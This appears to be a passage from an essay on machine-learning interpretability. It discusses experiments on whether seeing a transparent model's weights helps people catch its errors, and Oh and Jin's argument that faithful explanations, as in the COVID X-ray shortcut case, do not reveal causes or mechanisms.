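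Participants who saw the weights of the two-variable model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model as a black box. Following the predictions would have helped, since the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its estimate by an implausible $700,000. Surprisingly, in three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The exception was the experiment in which participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model. In the last experiment, a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed the difference.

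Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, participants who saw all eight weights also made the largest errors in guessing the model's predictions and in estimating prices, which fits that explanation.

This is a serious objection to the idea that showing people a transparent model will make them catch its mistakes, but a weaker one to using transparent models. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the weights and seeing where the model would fail, which is the kind of check that Rudin wants auditors to make. The participants were members of the public working with one model, not doctors or loan officers. The black-box group saw no explanation, so the experiments don't show that SHAP values would have helped more. Lai and colleagues cite studies in which highlighting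 important words gave people only limited help in spotting fake reviews.

### Whether either route shows how the world works

Oh and Jin argue that accuracy and faithfulness together don't reveal causes or mechanisms, and they support this with three cases, each harder to detect than the last.

In one study, networks learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. These markers differed between the positive and negative X-rays because the two sets came from different sources. The explanations were faithful, but recognizing that the markers weren't signs of disease required knowledge of radiology. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

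In the second case, the misleading pattern holds everywhere. If sick patients always lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones, a network that detects posture will pass every test on real patients. Researchers could expose the problem only by deliberately creating a case where a sick patient has a healthy patient's posture.

In the third case, which has no misleading variable, two models give the right output for every possible input, but only the first works the way the body does. Both can have perfectly faithful explanations, so a scientist who trusts the explanation will be right about the body only if she happens to have the first model.

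This last case is convincing about mechanisms but less so about causes. Oh and Jin also say a model can't reveal counterfactual relations, such as what would happen to a patient on another drug. But if a model gives the right outcome for every input, *including inputs that someone has deliberately changed*, its predictions already give that answer, however it works inside. Training on ordinary records can't guarantee this, because patients who took a drug may differ from those who didn't. This problem comes from the data, and experiments can remove it.

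Oh and Jin direct their argument at post-hoc explanations, but it also applies to construction-time scores. Their point that faithfulness depends on the model alone doesn't carry over directly, since an information value or an impurity score also uses real outcomes. Using those outcomes still doesn't show what caused them. Two towns could have identical records even if missed payments lead to penalty fees that cause defaults in the first, while illness causes both the missed payments and the defaults in the second. A bank would calculate the same information value, grow the same trees and fit the same weights in both towns, but cancelling the fees would prevent defaults only in the first.

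Building a model does let analysts use what they already know. They can leave out a variable such as the angina diagnosis, or restrict the model to relationships that make causal sense. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of a restricted model may then describe the world correctly, but they point out that the analyst supplied that part of the description. For example, if a bank constrained its model so that an extra missed payment could never raise anyone's score, it would learn nothing about borrowers from seeing that the finished curve never rises.
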